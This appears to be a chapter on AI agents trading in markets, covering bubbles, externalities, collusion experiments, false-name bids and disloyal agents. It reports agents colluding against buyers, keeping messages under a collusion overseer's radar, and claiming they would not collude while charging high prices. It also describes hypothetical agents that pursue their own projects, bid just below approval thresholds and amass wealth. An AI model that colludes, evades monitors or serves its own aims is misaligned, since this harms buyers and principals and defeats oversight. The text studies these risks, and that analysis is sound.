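Henning and colleagues found that language models mostly don't reproduce the price bubbles seen in human experimental markets. They tested six models from 2024 or earlier, filling each market with twenty copies of one model, each starting with 100 units of cash and four shares. The typical (root-mean-square) gap between the price and the share's fundamental value of 14 ranged from 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5.1 with GPT-3.5. The gap was 20.7 for the average price across nineteen human markets. Grok-2 and Mistral Large produced small bubbles that burst, and GPT-3.5's prices rose without crashing. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering. This is no more rational than a bubble, since any trader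 could have bought the cheap shares and kept them.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, reached a different conclusion. They tested 15 models in an experiment that Cars Hommes and colleagues had run with people in 2008. Six participants forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and a formula turns their forecasts into the price:

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) / 1.05

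The 3 is the asset's average dividend and the 1.05 reflects interest of 5 per cent. The fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60, which is also the price if everyone forecasts 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98.10, so a mistaken forecast that everyone shares turns out to be nearly correct. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Forecasts couldn't exceed 1,000, but participants learned of this limit only if they tried to exceed it.

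| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 100% | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 919 |
| o3-mini | 100% | 913 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 |
| People | 83% | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 428 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 |

The remaining seven models produced no bubbles either, though most of their forecasts were biased. Bubbles seem to require forecasters good enough to extrapolate an accelerating trend, but not good enough to work out that the answer is 60 and stick to it. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles only with its step-by-step reasoning switched on.

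Saxena and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the view that language models keep prices stable. The two studies had no model in common, and the largest bubbles came from reasoning models that Henning and colleagues did not test. The incentives also differed. Henning's agents traded with their own cash, knew that each share would be worth 14 at the end, and could profit from a bubble by selling. Saxena's agents earned money only for accurate forecasts, and a forecast more than 7 away from the price earned nothing. If the price is heading for 500, an agent that correctly believes the asset is worth 60 has to forecast about 500 to get paid. It can't sell the asset and help bring the price down. Saxena's study is therefore good evidence that language models can reinforce one another's expectations, but weaker evidence about what they would do when trading with their own money.

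The studies agree more closely about mixed markets. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market, though only two of them had produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. Bubbles appeared in about half of 50 runs, and in 12 per cent of runs they came after a fairly calm first half. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with four copies of each of their six models. One had a noticeable bubble, though it was smaller than those in markets of people. Three runs are too few to estimate a rate, but both results suggest that an operator can't show that a mixed market is stable by testing each model on its own.

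Adding a better model did not reliably help either. When Gemini 3 Flash joined five copies of Qwen3-14B, it began by forecasting 60 but earned little, so it switched to predicting what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 per period out of a possible 1,300, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles rose and burst faster than they did without it. GPT-5 Mini also stopped forecasting 60 but followed the trend more cautiously. The bubbles grew more slowly, but it earned only 320, so in this case the agent that served its principal better made the market less stable.

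Gemini 3 Flash, o3 and several other models recognised the experiment or knew its main result. This might explain some of the stable prices, but it can't be the whole explanation, since o3 recognised the experiment and still produced a bubble every time.

A bubble in processor time for tonight is unlikely, because that time is worthless tomorrow and most buyers want to use it. The risk would grow if agents could trade claims on future computing time. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) proposes contracts of this kind for tokens, the units of text by which providers charge for language models. A bubble in such contracts would mainly move money between traders, but it could also lead an operator to build capacity that nobody needs. Prohibiting resale would prevent this, but it would also stop traders from correcting a bad allocation by trading again.

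### Costs that fall on other people

Allocative efficiency counts only the gains of buyers and sellers. Suppose the buyer at 90 in the original cluster market runs a job that floods the network, and the delays cost other users 60. Economists call such a cost an *externality*. The market makes the usual three trades, with a surplus of 120 and an efficiency of 100 per cent, but total welfare is only 60. Without this job, the buyers at 100 and 70 would buy from the sellers at 30 and 45, and total welfare would be 95.

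The operator could charge for the harm. If it knows that the harm averages 20 per hour sold but not which job causes it, it might add 20 to the price of every hour. The results are as follows, counting the charge as a transfer to the operator and not as a loss:

| | Surplus from trade | Harm to others | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 120 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 on every hour | 115 | 60 | 55 |
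| 60 on the harmful job only | 95 | 0 | 95 |

The flat charge makes things worse because it drives out the harmless buyer at 70, whose trade was worth only 5, while the harmful job is valuable enough to go ahead anyway. A charge on the harmful job alone works, but the operator has to know which job it is and how much damage it does.

Banning the job also gives a total of 95, and requires knowing only that the job does more harm than good. But if the job were worth 150 instead of 90, it would be best to let it run, for a total of 120 after subtracting the harm. An agent facing a charge of 60 would choose to run it on its own, whereas a ban would keep the total at 95.

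An exchange can calculate the right charge when the people harmed are also bidders. Harris and colleagues' auction sets its VCG charges this way. Suppose three unrelated requests value the front of the queue at 90, 60 and 30, the middle position is worth half as much to each, and the last is worth nothing. The first request pays 45, because without its bid the other two would each move up one place, which is worth 30 to one and 15 to the other. The exchange has these numbers only because the other two have bid, and bidding honestly is best for them.

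People who take no part in the auction report nothing. If the operator asked them about the harm, those who expected compensation would have a reason to exaggerate it, and the agent causing it would have a reason to deny it. The amount of harm can also vary, since the same job may do none on a quiet network.

Even researchers who measure welfare often leave such costs out. Harris and colleagues valued each request's place in the queue but not the length of the wait. By this measure, sorting requests only by their bids did better than the auction, although it broke up the groups and in one test made the average wait twelve times as long. Lovén and colleagues subtract externalities such as energy use and congestion in their definition of welfare. But their market maximises only what the agents say the services are worth, and a planner sets the weight on externalities.

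*BLAST* measures social welfare in its radio market by adding up only the gains of the buyer and seller in each trade, which can leave out large losses to other operators. The value of a frequency to an operator is proportional to log₂(1 + signal/(noise + interference)). If the signal is 15 times the noise and there is no interference, the logarithm is 4. If a neighbour's transmissions add interference of four times the noise, the logarithm falls to 2, and the frequency loses half its value. A sale that does this to a third operator's frequency can still count as a pure gain.

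An operator can measure radio interference and network traffic, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on what agents report. But a job that sends a million fraudulent emails may use no more processor time or network capacity than an honest one, and its victims may have no connection with the cluster.

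## Collusion among AI traders

Agents that reason about prices can collude, unlike random traders, which each draw their bids and asks without regard to the others. When the cluster's three cheapest sellers all ask 84, as in the earlier example, the buyers lose more than half of their combined gain, although the surplus barely changes.

This arrangement is hard to keep up. Only two buyers will pay 84, so the seller with a cost of 65 may earn nothing, when it could earn 18 by asking 83. Sellers that choose their asks at random often ask more than 84 too, but eventually one of them asks less and makes the sale. A high price lasts only if something keeps the sellers from undercutting one another.

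Language-model agents could coordinate by sending messages, by reasoning alike, or by signalling through their quotes. For instance, one agent could raise its ask and wait to see whether the others follow.

In *overt collusion*, traders tell each other they intend to cooperate and agree on how, while in *tacit collusion* they coordinate without discussing it. Economists often add the condition that the traders would punish anyone who stopped cooperating. By that definition, copies of an AI that ask the same price only because they reason alike aren't colluding, although their customers pay as much as if they were.

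### The temptation to undercut

Most experiments on collusion between algorithms use a pricing game instead of an auction. Two firms make similar products at a cost of 1 per unit, and each sets a price every period. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100A / (A + B + 1), where A = e^(4(2 − p₁)) and B = e^(4(2 − p₂))

A firm that lowers its price takes some customers from its rival and attracts others who would have bought nothing. If the game lasts only one period, both firms charge 1.47 in the Nash equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 for each product. The formula also shows how much a firm can gain by undercutting:

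| | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.92 | 41 | 20 |

If firm 1 cuts its price to 1.66, its profit rises by 7 for one period. But if the cut starts a price war in which both firms charge 1.47 for even one period before returning to 1.92, firm 1 loses 12. A firm that expects this response does better by keeping its price high.

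In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had programs play this game using Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which price earns the most in each situation. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. If one program undercut the other, the other punished it with lower prices for a while and then gradually returned to a high price. This also happened when the firms had different costs, when there were more of them, and when demand was uncertain.

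Q-learning programs need long and costly training, and competitors can easily exploit them, so it was unclear whether real firms would use them to set prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced them with copies of GPT-4, which needs no extra training. Each copy was given the prices of the last 100 periods and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. It wasn't told the demand formula or that its rival was a program, and the two couldn't exchange messages.

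Fish and colleagues ran 21 games of 300 periods with each of two prompts. Both prompts told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first repeated that it shouldn't undermine profitability, while the second mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the Nash level with both prompts, but the first led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. Neither prompt suggested cooperating with the rival, so a firm could end up with an agent that prices this way without intending to.

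The agents' notes sometimes mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this affected prices, Fish and colleagues reset games to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged 0.039 more on average, about 5 per cent of the monopolist's profit margin. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount. The agents' written concerns therefore affect their prices, though any one sentence has a small effect.

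In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the prompt that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.19, both roughly halfway between the Nash and monopoly levels.

### From prices to auctions

An appendix to the same study reports an experiment with a repeated first-price auction, in which two agents bid for an item worth the same to both. In the Nash equilibrium, both bid the full value and make no profit. Agents told in the prompt that lower bids lead to lower payments each made an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for agents told that higher bids win more often.

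For an item worth 100, the seller therefore receives about 77 under the first prompt and about 99 under the second. No surplus is lost, because one of the two bidders always gets the item and both value it equally. An operator measuring only allocative efficiency would see a perfect score in both cases. The experiment had only 12 runs per prompt, but the difference in seller revenue is large.

Agents can also collude by limiting supply. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), firms run by GPT-4 chose how much to produce, and average prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash level. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which firms that sold several products divided the market by specialising, although they couldn't communicate directly. Agents selling time on a computing cluster might similarly divide the day, with one taking the morning hours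 and another the evening hours.

Optimising agents' prompts can make collusion more reliable. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents with optimised prompts kept prices steadier than those with ordinary prompts, and still colluded in markets with different demand. A principal that keeps whichever prompt earns the most might therefore select for collusion without knowing it.

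### Testing whether anyone punishes a price cut

High prices alone don't show that agents are threatening to punish one another. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test for such threats by copying a market while it is running and forcing one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period, typically by 10 per cent. They then compare its rival's next prices in the copy and the original. A rival that only maximises its current profit would also lower its price, by roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the cut. To count as punishment, the response must be stronger than this and make the cut unprofitable.

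Q-learning programs in the pricing game passed this test, lowering their price by 1.3 times the original cut. Of nine language-model agents that Tran and Yu prompted but didn't train, only GPT-5.2 responded strongly enough to count as punishing. It fully matched a 10 per cent cut, but it reached prices typical of a cartel in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit wasn't significantly above the Nash level.

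Many of the other agents seemed to misread the market. When Tran and Yu multiplied all prices by ten, as if changing the currency, six of seven agents changed how far they priced above or below the competitive level, even after adjusting for the new scale. A firm with a sound strategy wouldn't do this, so these agents were probably anchoring on numbers in the prompt.

These results also weaken part of the evidence from Fish and colleagues, who found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price and took this as consistent with rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a model instructed to consider only the current period, for which punishing a rival would serve no purpose. The prices that Fish and colleagues recorded were still high, but it is less certain that the threat of retaliation kept them high.

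Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, against two kinds of rival to see how two markets with the same prices can differ. One rival always copied the model's last price, which taught the model to keep its price high. When Tran and Yu paired this model with a copy of itself, both charged twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the Nash profit. But neither reacted when the other cut its price, so either could have earned more by undercutting.

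The other rival frequently undercut the model, which learned to match the cuts. In the example that Tran and Yu examine most closely, two copies of the model again charged twice their cost and earned almost the same profit. This time each copy fully matched a 10 per cent cut, which made the cut unprofitable. Copies from only four of the nine training runs enforced high prices in this way, and only against fairly large cuts.

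Buyers pay the same in both markets, but the remedies differ. A single new seller could undercut the first pair and take their customers indefinitely, whereas the second pair would respond by lowering their prices. Agents that merely misread the market may need clearer information about it.

### Sellers that can send messages

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested collusion in a market much closer to the cluster. Five buyers each valued a lot of metal at $100, and five sellers each had a cost of $80. Each agent could trade one lot in each of 30 rounds, and could keep a record of past rounds and a plan for later ones. All the agents were copies of GPT-4.1, except in experiments that varied the model.

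In the market Agrawal and colleagues studied, trades happened only at the end of each round, when the exchange matched the highest bids with the lowest asks. Each pair traded at the midpoint of its bid and ask. Agrawal and colleagues call this a continuous double auction, but it was more like a repeated call market with a separate price for each pair.

In the basic version, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who read it in the next round. The buyers had no such channel. Agrawal and colleagues compared ten sessions with messages and ten without. They also varied the sellers' models, added pressure from a chief executive, and introduced an overseer that read the messages.

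The paper doesn't report the number of trades, but we can estimate it from the average price and the sellers' total profit. Sellers earn the sale price minus $80. With messages, the average price was $90.52, so sellers earned an average of $10.52 per trade. Their total profit was $450.60, which suggests about 43 trades out of a possible 150. This total must be for all five sellers together, because one seller could make at most 30 sales.

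| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Estimated trades out of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 sellers, mixed buyers | $91.44 | $603 | 53 |
| Mixed sellers, mixed buyers | $89.37 | $638 | 68 |
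| Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, mixed buyers | $88.63 | $536 | 62 |

The estimates are rough because the published price is an average per round, which gives a round with one trade as much weight as a round with five, and because profits varied widely between sessions. Applying the average price to the ends of the published 95 per cent confidence intervals for profit gives 36 to 50 trades with messages and 50 to 119 without.

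### What the messages changed

Sellers that could send messages clearly tried to collude, urging each other to be patient and not to undercut. Their asks stayed above $90 on average and became more alike over time, whereas sellers without messages asked less after the first ten rounds. A separate model, GPT-4.1-mini, also rated the sellers' written reasoning as more coordinated when they could communicate.

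The attempt doesn't seem to have been profitable. Sellers made less in total with messages than without, although the confidence intervals overlap. If every possible trade had taken place at $90, sellers would have earned $1,500 together, more than twice what they earned in any condition. A competent cartel could have sold all 150 lots at $99 and earned $2,850.

The buyers probably lost more. Each trade creates $20 of surplus, so the 43 trades with messages would realise 29 per cent of the maximum and the 79 without would realise 53 per cent. By the same estimates, the buyers' combined gain was about $410 with messages and $980 without. Most of this difference comes from the lost trades, and only a small part from the higher price.

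In the cluster, sellers who all asked 84 took money from the buyers but hardly changed the total surplus. Here, sellers who colluded poorly seem to have destroyed a good deal of surplus without getting richer. An operator that watched only prices could therefore miss most of the damage.

### The problem with a benchmark of $90

In the market Agrawal and colleagues study, which has five identical buyers and five identical sellers, every price between $80 and $100 is a competitive equilibrium. They treat the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price and count higher prices as a sign of collusion, but the midpoint is only a convention for splitting the gains equally.

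Even the average price of $96.26 under pressure is therefore a possible competitive price. Comparing the conditions with each other is more useful than comparing prices with $90, because it shows what changed when sellers could communicate. For trade prices, that comparison is only suggestive because the confidence intervals overlap, running from $88.06 to $92.87 with messages and from $86.18 to $89.69 without.

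Adding a sixth seller would improve the test, because it would lower the competitive price to $80, as adding a fifth seller did in the earlier market of identical traders. Prices well above $80 would then need an explanation, but it might not be collusion, because random traders' prices would also stay above $80.

Struski and colleagues raise the related objection that researchers can infer collusion from high prices only if they know where prices would settle without it. In the repeat of Smith's classroom market, language models often missed the equilibrium, even though sellers could not exchange messages to organise a cartel. Theory predicted a price of $2.00, but the average in the last round was $1.82 with GPT-5.4 and $2.24 with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

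One-cent price steps are weak evidence of tacit collusion. Agrawal and colleagues count an ask that falls by one cent during a stalemate as a possible sign of it, but agents in the classroom market also moved mostly in one-cent steps, to get ahead of rivals. The messages in Agrawal's experiment are good evidence of overt attempts to collude.

### Pressure, oversight and different models

The company's chief executive pressured each seller with a message saying that management was tracking the average price of its trades, and that the seller would be "decommissioned" if it didn't maintain healthy profit margins. Prices rose to about $96, and the estimated number of trades fell to 23.

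This may not have been collusion, as Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. All five sellers had received the same message, and a seller trying to keep its average price high has a reason to refuse cheap sales whatever the others do. Principals can therefore produce the effects of a cartel by giving separate agents the same badly chosen target.

The overseer scored the sellers' messages each round for signs of collusion. The prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading licences if caught. If the overseer ever gave the highest score, the sellers received another warning and could send at most five characters at a time. Sellers often got caught early, and some then carried on with a single arrow, an emoji or the word "wait".

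Still, the overseer seems to have helped. The average price fell from $90.52 to $86.24, and the estimated number of trades rose from 43 to 58. But when the chief executive also put pressure on the sellers, prices stayed at about $96. Removing the messages led to more trades than monitoring them did, according to the estimates.

In the experiment with different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet compromised with buyers more readily than GPT-4.1. The group of three GPT-4.1 sellers and two Claude sellers made the highest profit, though the differences between groups are well within the uncertainty. Mixing the models brought the average price slightly below that of GPT-4.1 alone, which may have helped buyers a little, but sellers still did well.

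### One agent under several names

An agent that can open several accounts may not need partners to collude. Strategy-proof rules usually assume that each bidder submits only one set of bids. Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara studied what happens when this assumption fails and called the extra bids *false-name bids*.

Suppose one agent values a processor hour and a block of memory at 100 together, and a second agent values the same pair at 80. Neither agent has any use for one resource without the other. If both bid honestly under VCG rules, the first agent wins the pair and pays 80, which is the value the second agent loses by not getting it.

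The second agent can instead open two accounts, and bid 90 for the hour with one and 90 for the memory with the other. Together these bids total 180 and beat the rival's 100. Without the first account, the rival's bid of 100 would win. The second account's winning bid is 90, so the first account pays the difference of 10. The second account also pays 10 by the same calculation, so the agent pays 20 for a pair worth 80 to it, and the surplus falls from 100 to 80.

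The trick can backfire. If a third agent had bid 85 for the hour alone, the first account would have paid 85 and the second 10, or 95 in total. *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) considers a stronger version in which an agent can withdraw some of its false bids after seeing the result.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* proves that bidders gain nothing from using false names under VCG rules if every bidder treats the goods as substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. This result covers auctions of identical hours in which each extra hour is worth less to a bidder than the last, but not auctions of processor and memory, because the agent needs both.

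It also doesn't cover McAfee's double auction, where even a trader with a single unit can gain from a false name. In the cluster, the highest unmatched bid of 50 and the lowest unmatched ask of 85 set a price of 67.50. The seller asking 30 could open a second account as a buyer and bid 55. The price would rise to 70, and all three pairs would still trade. The false buyer wins nothing and gets its deposit back, so a spending cap doesn't prevent this. The seller needs to know roughly what the others are bidding, because a false bid of 56 would push the price above 70, the exchange would drop the third pair, and the remaining sellers would receive only 65.

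Designers can write auction rules under which bidders never gain by using false names, but these rules can lose much of the surplus. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites a proof that, under reasonable conditions, such an auction for m items can't guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the largest possible surplus, which is 20 per cent for nine items. Typical results may be much better than this worst case, but the weak guarantee gives an operator a good reason to check identities instead.

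### Checking identities and limiting messages

The cluster's operator could link every account to a verified principal and treat all of that principal's bids as coming from one trader. This would stop a single firm from posing as several, provided that the operator verifies people and companies rather than programs, which are easy to copy. It wouldn't stop two firms from cooperating. For example, a genuine customer who is a friend of the seller at 30 could submit the bid of 55. Separate principals may also use copies of the same model, and they would all pass the check.

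Blocking messages between sellers is probably worthwhile, because the number of trades seems to depend heavily on it. But an exchange controls only its own channels, and in August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other. The pricing experiments also produced high prices without any messages.

An overseer who relies on agents' messages to detect collusion could easily miss a cartel whose messages look harmless and punish agents whose talk of collusion has no effect. Sellers in Agrawal's market looked for wording that wouldn't alarm the overseer. When Tran and Yu let a group of trading agents send messages, most of the messages proposed acting together, but no agent responded when another departed from the plan.

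Forcing a price cut in a copy of the market is a better test, because it measures what the agents do. But the operator would need to copy agents that belong to other people, which may be difficult, or persuade their principals to enter them in a trial market. Even then, the agents might face different rivals in the real market.

An operator might also ask principals to tell their agents not to collude. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 mini responds to such instructions. But the principals who would write these instructions profit from high prices. Asking the agent whether it would collude is no substitute, because GPT-4 told Fish and colleagues that it wouldn't help a user collude, even though the same model had charged high prices in their experiment.

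### Making sellers less alike

Keppo and colleagues tested which differences between sellers weaken collusion. The sellers were agents running on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and they played a repeated pricing game. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit, and "short-sighted" agents had instructions to maximise short-term profit.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
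|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
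| Five patient agents | 3% |

Mixing models is therefore not enough by itself to prevent collusion. The larger and smaller models colluded almost as well as two equal ones, with the larger model setting the price and the smaller one following. Fish and colleagues likewise found high prices when the two firms used different prompts. Differences in aims, information or type of algorithm reduced collusion much more, but the operator can't choose these for agents that belong to others.

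A cluster operator can try to attract more sellers. Keppo and colleagues found that going from two sellers to three made the price increase larger, but going from three to five nearly eliminated it. These results come from one family of models, and the study didn't test whether agents punished undercutting, so they are better evidence about the direction of the effect than about how many sellers a cluster needs.

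The operator also controls what agents can see. In a sealed call market, a seller can't see a rival's ask and respond to it, and it may not learn who undercut whom. Publishing only the clearing price would keep most of this information hidden and still let weaker agents learn when hours are usually cheap. But with only three or four sellers, a fall in that price may be enough for the others to infer that one of them has stopped colluding.

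## Agents that pursue the wrong aims

Sellers that collude usually serve their principals, who want more money. But an agent can bid independently, follow every auction rule and still pursue the wrong aim. Auction rules don't correct this, and the usual measure of a market's success may not reveal it.

### Efficiency by reported and by true values

In the earlier example of a spending cap, a single false bid of 95 from the buyer at 50 displaced the buyer at 70 in the cluster's call market. How efficient that market was depends on whose numbers we use:

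| | From the bids and asks | From the principals' true values |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the three buyers | 285 | 240 |
| Cost to the three sellers | 140 | 140 |
| Surplus | 145 | 100 |
| Largest possible surplus | 145 | 120 |
| Efficiency | 100% | 83% |

Any price between 70 and 85 is a competitive equilibrium under the reported numbers, so the principal of the agent that bid 95 loses between 20 and 35. The bad bid also raises the reported surplus from 120 to 145, so an operator who tracked that figure would think the market had improved.

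The operator learns nothing from the perfect score in the first column. A call market matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, which maximises the reported surplus whatever the bids are. The exchange would still record 100 per cent if all eight traders chose their quotes at random.

An experimenter can check the results against the values assigned to the traders, but the operator of an open market has only the bids.

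### Three agents that send the same bid

An agent might misunderstand its principal and bid 95 for the hour, which is worth 50 to the principal. Perhaps the principal called the job urgent, meaning it had to finish this week, and the agent took this to mean tonight.

Another agent might understand its instructions but ignore them because it wants the hour for its own project. The principal would then pay for the hour and get nothing.

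A third agent might be loyal to a principal who runs a fraud. The hour really is worth 95 to that principal, but the fraud costs its victims 60.

| Reason for the bid of 95 | Worth to the principal | Harm to others | Surplus minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misunderstood its instructions | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| The agent wants the hour for itself | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| The principal is running a fraud | 95 | 60 | 85 |

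In each case the total would be 120 if the buyer at 70 had received the hour instead. (The table counts only what people gain, so it gives no weight to the disloyal agent's own project.)

A trading rule that receives only bids and payments cannot detect any of these problems, because an agent whose principal has harmless work worth 95 tonight would send the same bid. That agent ought to win, but the rule has to treat all four agents alike.

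*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) suggests that higher bids may need additional approval. If the operator requires the principal to confirm any bid above 80, the principal will probably catch the misunderstanding. But a disloyal agent that knows the threshold can bid 79 and still beat the buyer at 70, at a price of 72, without needing its principal's approval. The rule also won't stop the fraudster, who will approve the bid.

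A written record of what the principal wanted would help after something has gone wrong. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, Anthropic has considered having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. A principal could compare the agent's purchases with this document to find both misunderstandings and disloyalty. To find the fraud, someone has to examine what the job does or listen to the victims.

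### What an agent can learn in five minutes

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues divide the problem of building a faithful agent into finding out what the principal wants and making sure the agent acts on it. In their view, the first part can fail if the principal cannot state its preferences fully or consistently, or if the agent misinterprets what the principal states.

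Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how much this matters in a real exchange of goods. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched the books, haggled and made deals on an open trading floor to try to get everyone a book they would enjoy. Clubic reported 201 participants.

Each participant also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agent understood that person. After a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking agreed with the participant's on 61 per cent of pairs of books.

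Ten books make 45 pairs, and an agent got about 27 of them right. Tossing a coin would get 22 or 23 right. Anthropic calls the agents' result surprisingly good for such a short conversation, and it may well be, but an agent choosing between two of these books would still pick the one its person liked less about four times in ten.

The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants. In the earlier Project Deal, Anthropic saw an agent buy its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Better bargaining would have lowered the price, but he would still have ended up with a duplicate.

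Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. According to Clubic, half of the agents had instructions to be ruthless, while the other half also had to try to make sure that everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. But a ruthless agent scored only 0.02 points higher than a cooperative one, whereas an agent running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than one running on Haiku.

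These scores used Claude's ranking of the books rather than the participant's own. They therefore measure how well an agent got what Claude believed its person wanted, as in the first column of the table of reported and true values. The two rankings disagreed on 39 per cent of pairs, so Opus probably used some of its advantage to get people books they didn't especially want.

Project Swap is therefore good evidence that misunderstanding can do more harm than poor trading, at least for something as personal as a book. It isn't evidence about disloyal agents, because Anthropic didn't test agents with aims of their own.

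An agent should be less likely to pursue the wrong aims when it has less to learn about what its principal wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare someone selling a house, who mostly cares about price and speed, with someone buying one, who may care about dozens of things. An agent that buys processor time needs only one number, although working out that number may require knowing the deadline, the customer and what happens if the job fails. Its principal might do better to spend effort explaining these than improving the bidding strategy.

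### Do markets remove bad agents by taking their money?

An operator might hope that none of this matters in the long run, because an agent that keeps paying 77.50 for hours worth 50 would run out of money and better agents would take over.

Economists have long made this argument about firms and investors. In 1950 Armen Alchian argued that profitable firms survive competition whether or not anyone in them set out to maximise profit. *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses* (2011) traces the financial-market version to Milton Friedman and largely confirms it in a model where investors hold different beliefs. Lawrence Blume and David Easley stated it precisely in 2006. In their version, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) explains, all surviving traders come to hold the same beliefs, which approach the truth.

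For example, in a small betting market, two traders bet each evening on whether demand for computing will rise the next day, which it does 70 per cent of the time. One trader knows this, and the other thinks the chance is 50 per cent. Each starts with 100 credits and always bets everything it has, split between the two outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it believes. The traders then share the pot in proportion to how much each bet on the correct outcome.

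On the first evening, the informed trader bets 70 credits on a rise and 30 against it, while the other bets 50 each way. If demand rises, they split the 200-credit pot in proportion to their bets on a rise, so the informed trader gets 117 and the other gets 83. If demand doesn't rise, they get 75 and 125. Every rise multiplies the ratio of the informed trader's wealth to the other's by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and every evening without a rise multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6.

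After ten evenings with seven rises, the ratio of the informed trader's credits to the other trader's is 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3, so the informed trader has 139 of the 200 credits. After a hundred evenings with seventy rises, the ratio is about 3,700, and the market has moved nearly all the credits to the trader with the right belief without anyone having to judge who was right.

Market selection needs time to work, however. If demand rises on six or fewer of the first ten evenings, which happens 35 per cent of the time, the informed trader is the poorer of the two. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* presents a model in which market selection fails because new traders keep arriving and old ones leave. The richest traders at any moment are those who made bold bets and were lucky, while well-informed traders leave before their advantage can make them richer. Companies replace AI models every few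 months, so selection among them may have the same problem.

Selection can also go wrong when good traders all make the same choice. *Darwinian Adverse Selection* (2015) describes people choosing between two ferries, one of them better maintained. Every rational passenger boards the better ferry, while irrational passengers board either one. If the better ferry sinks, only irrational passengers survive. A market full of copies of one excellent model runs a similar risk.

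The market may also favor conformists. In the model of *An Evolutionary Analysis of Narrative Selection* (2025), the investors most likely to survive take other people's beliefs into account when they interpret news. This can work well, because selection also keeps those beliefs fairly accurate. But the market may slowly replace agents that make independent judgements, even if the operator wants them.

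### Wealth for the wrong agent

Even when selection works perfectly, it favors agents that make money, regardless of their aims. In the betting market, the informed trader's wealth grows at the same rate whether the trader plans to spend it on medical research or fraud.

A misaligned agent may have an advantage, because serving a principal costs money. Suppose three agents start with 100 credits each and spend all their credits on processor time every evening. The first is loyal but incompetent, and loses 10 per cent each evening. The second and third are capable, and make 10 per cent. The second pays its profit to its principal each evening. The third persuades its principal to let it reinvest, but is really saving for a project of its own.

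| Agent | At the start | After 10 evenings | After 20 evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal but incompetent | 100 | 35 | 12 |
| Capable, pays out its profits | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capable, saves for its own project | 100 | 259 | 673 |

The market penalizes the incompetent agent, as the argument implies. But by the twentieth evening the disloyal agent has 86 per cent of the money and can outbid both others for any hour it wants. The 10 per cent return can't last once the disloyal agent has bought most of the available hours, but by then it has the resources for its project.

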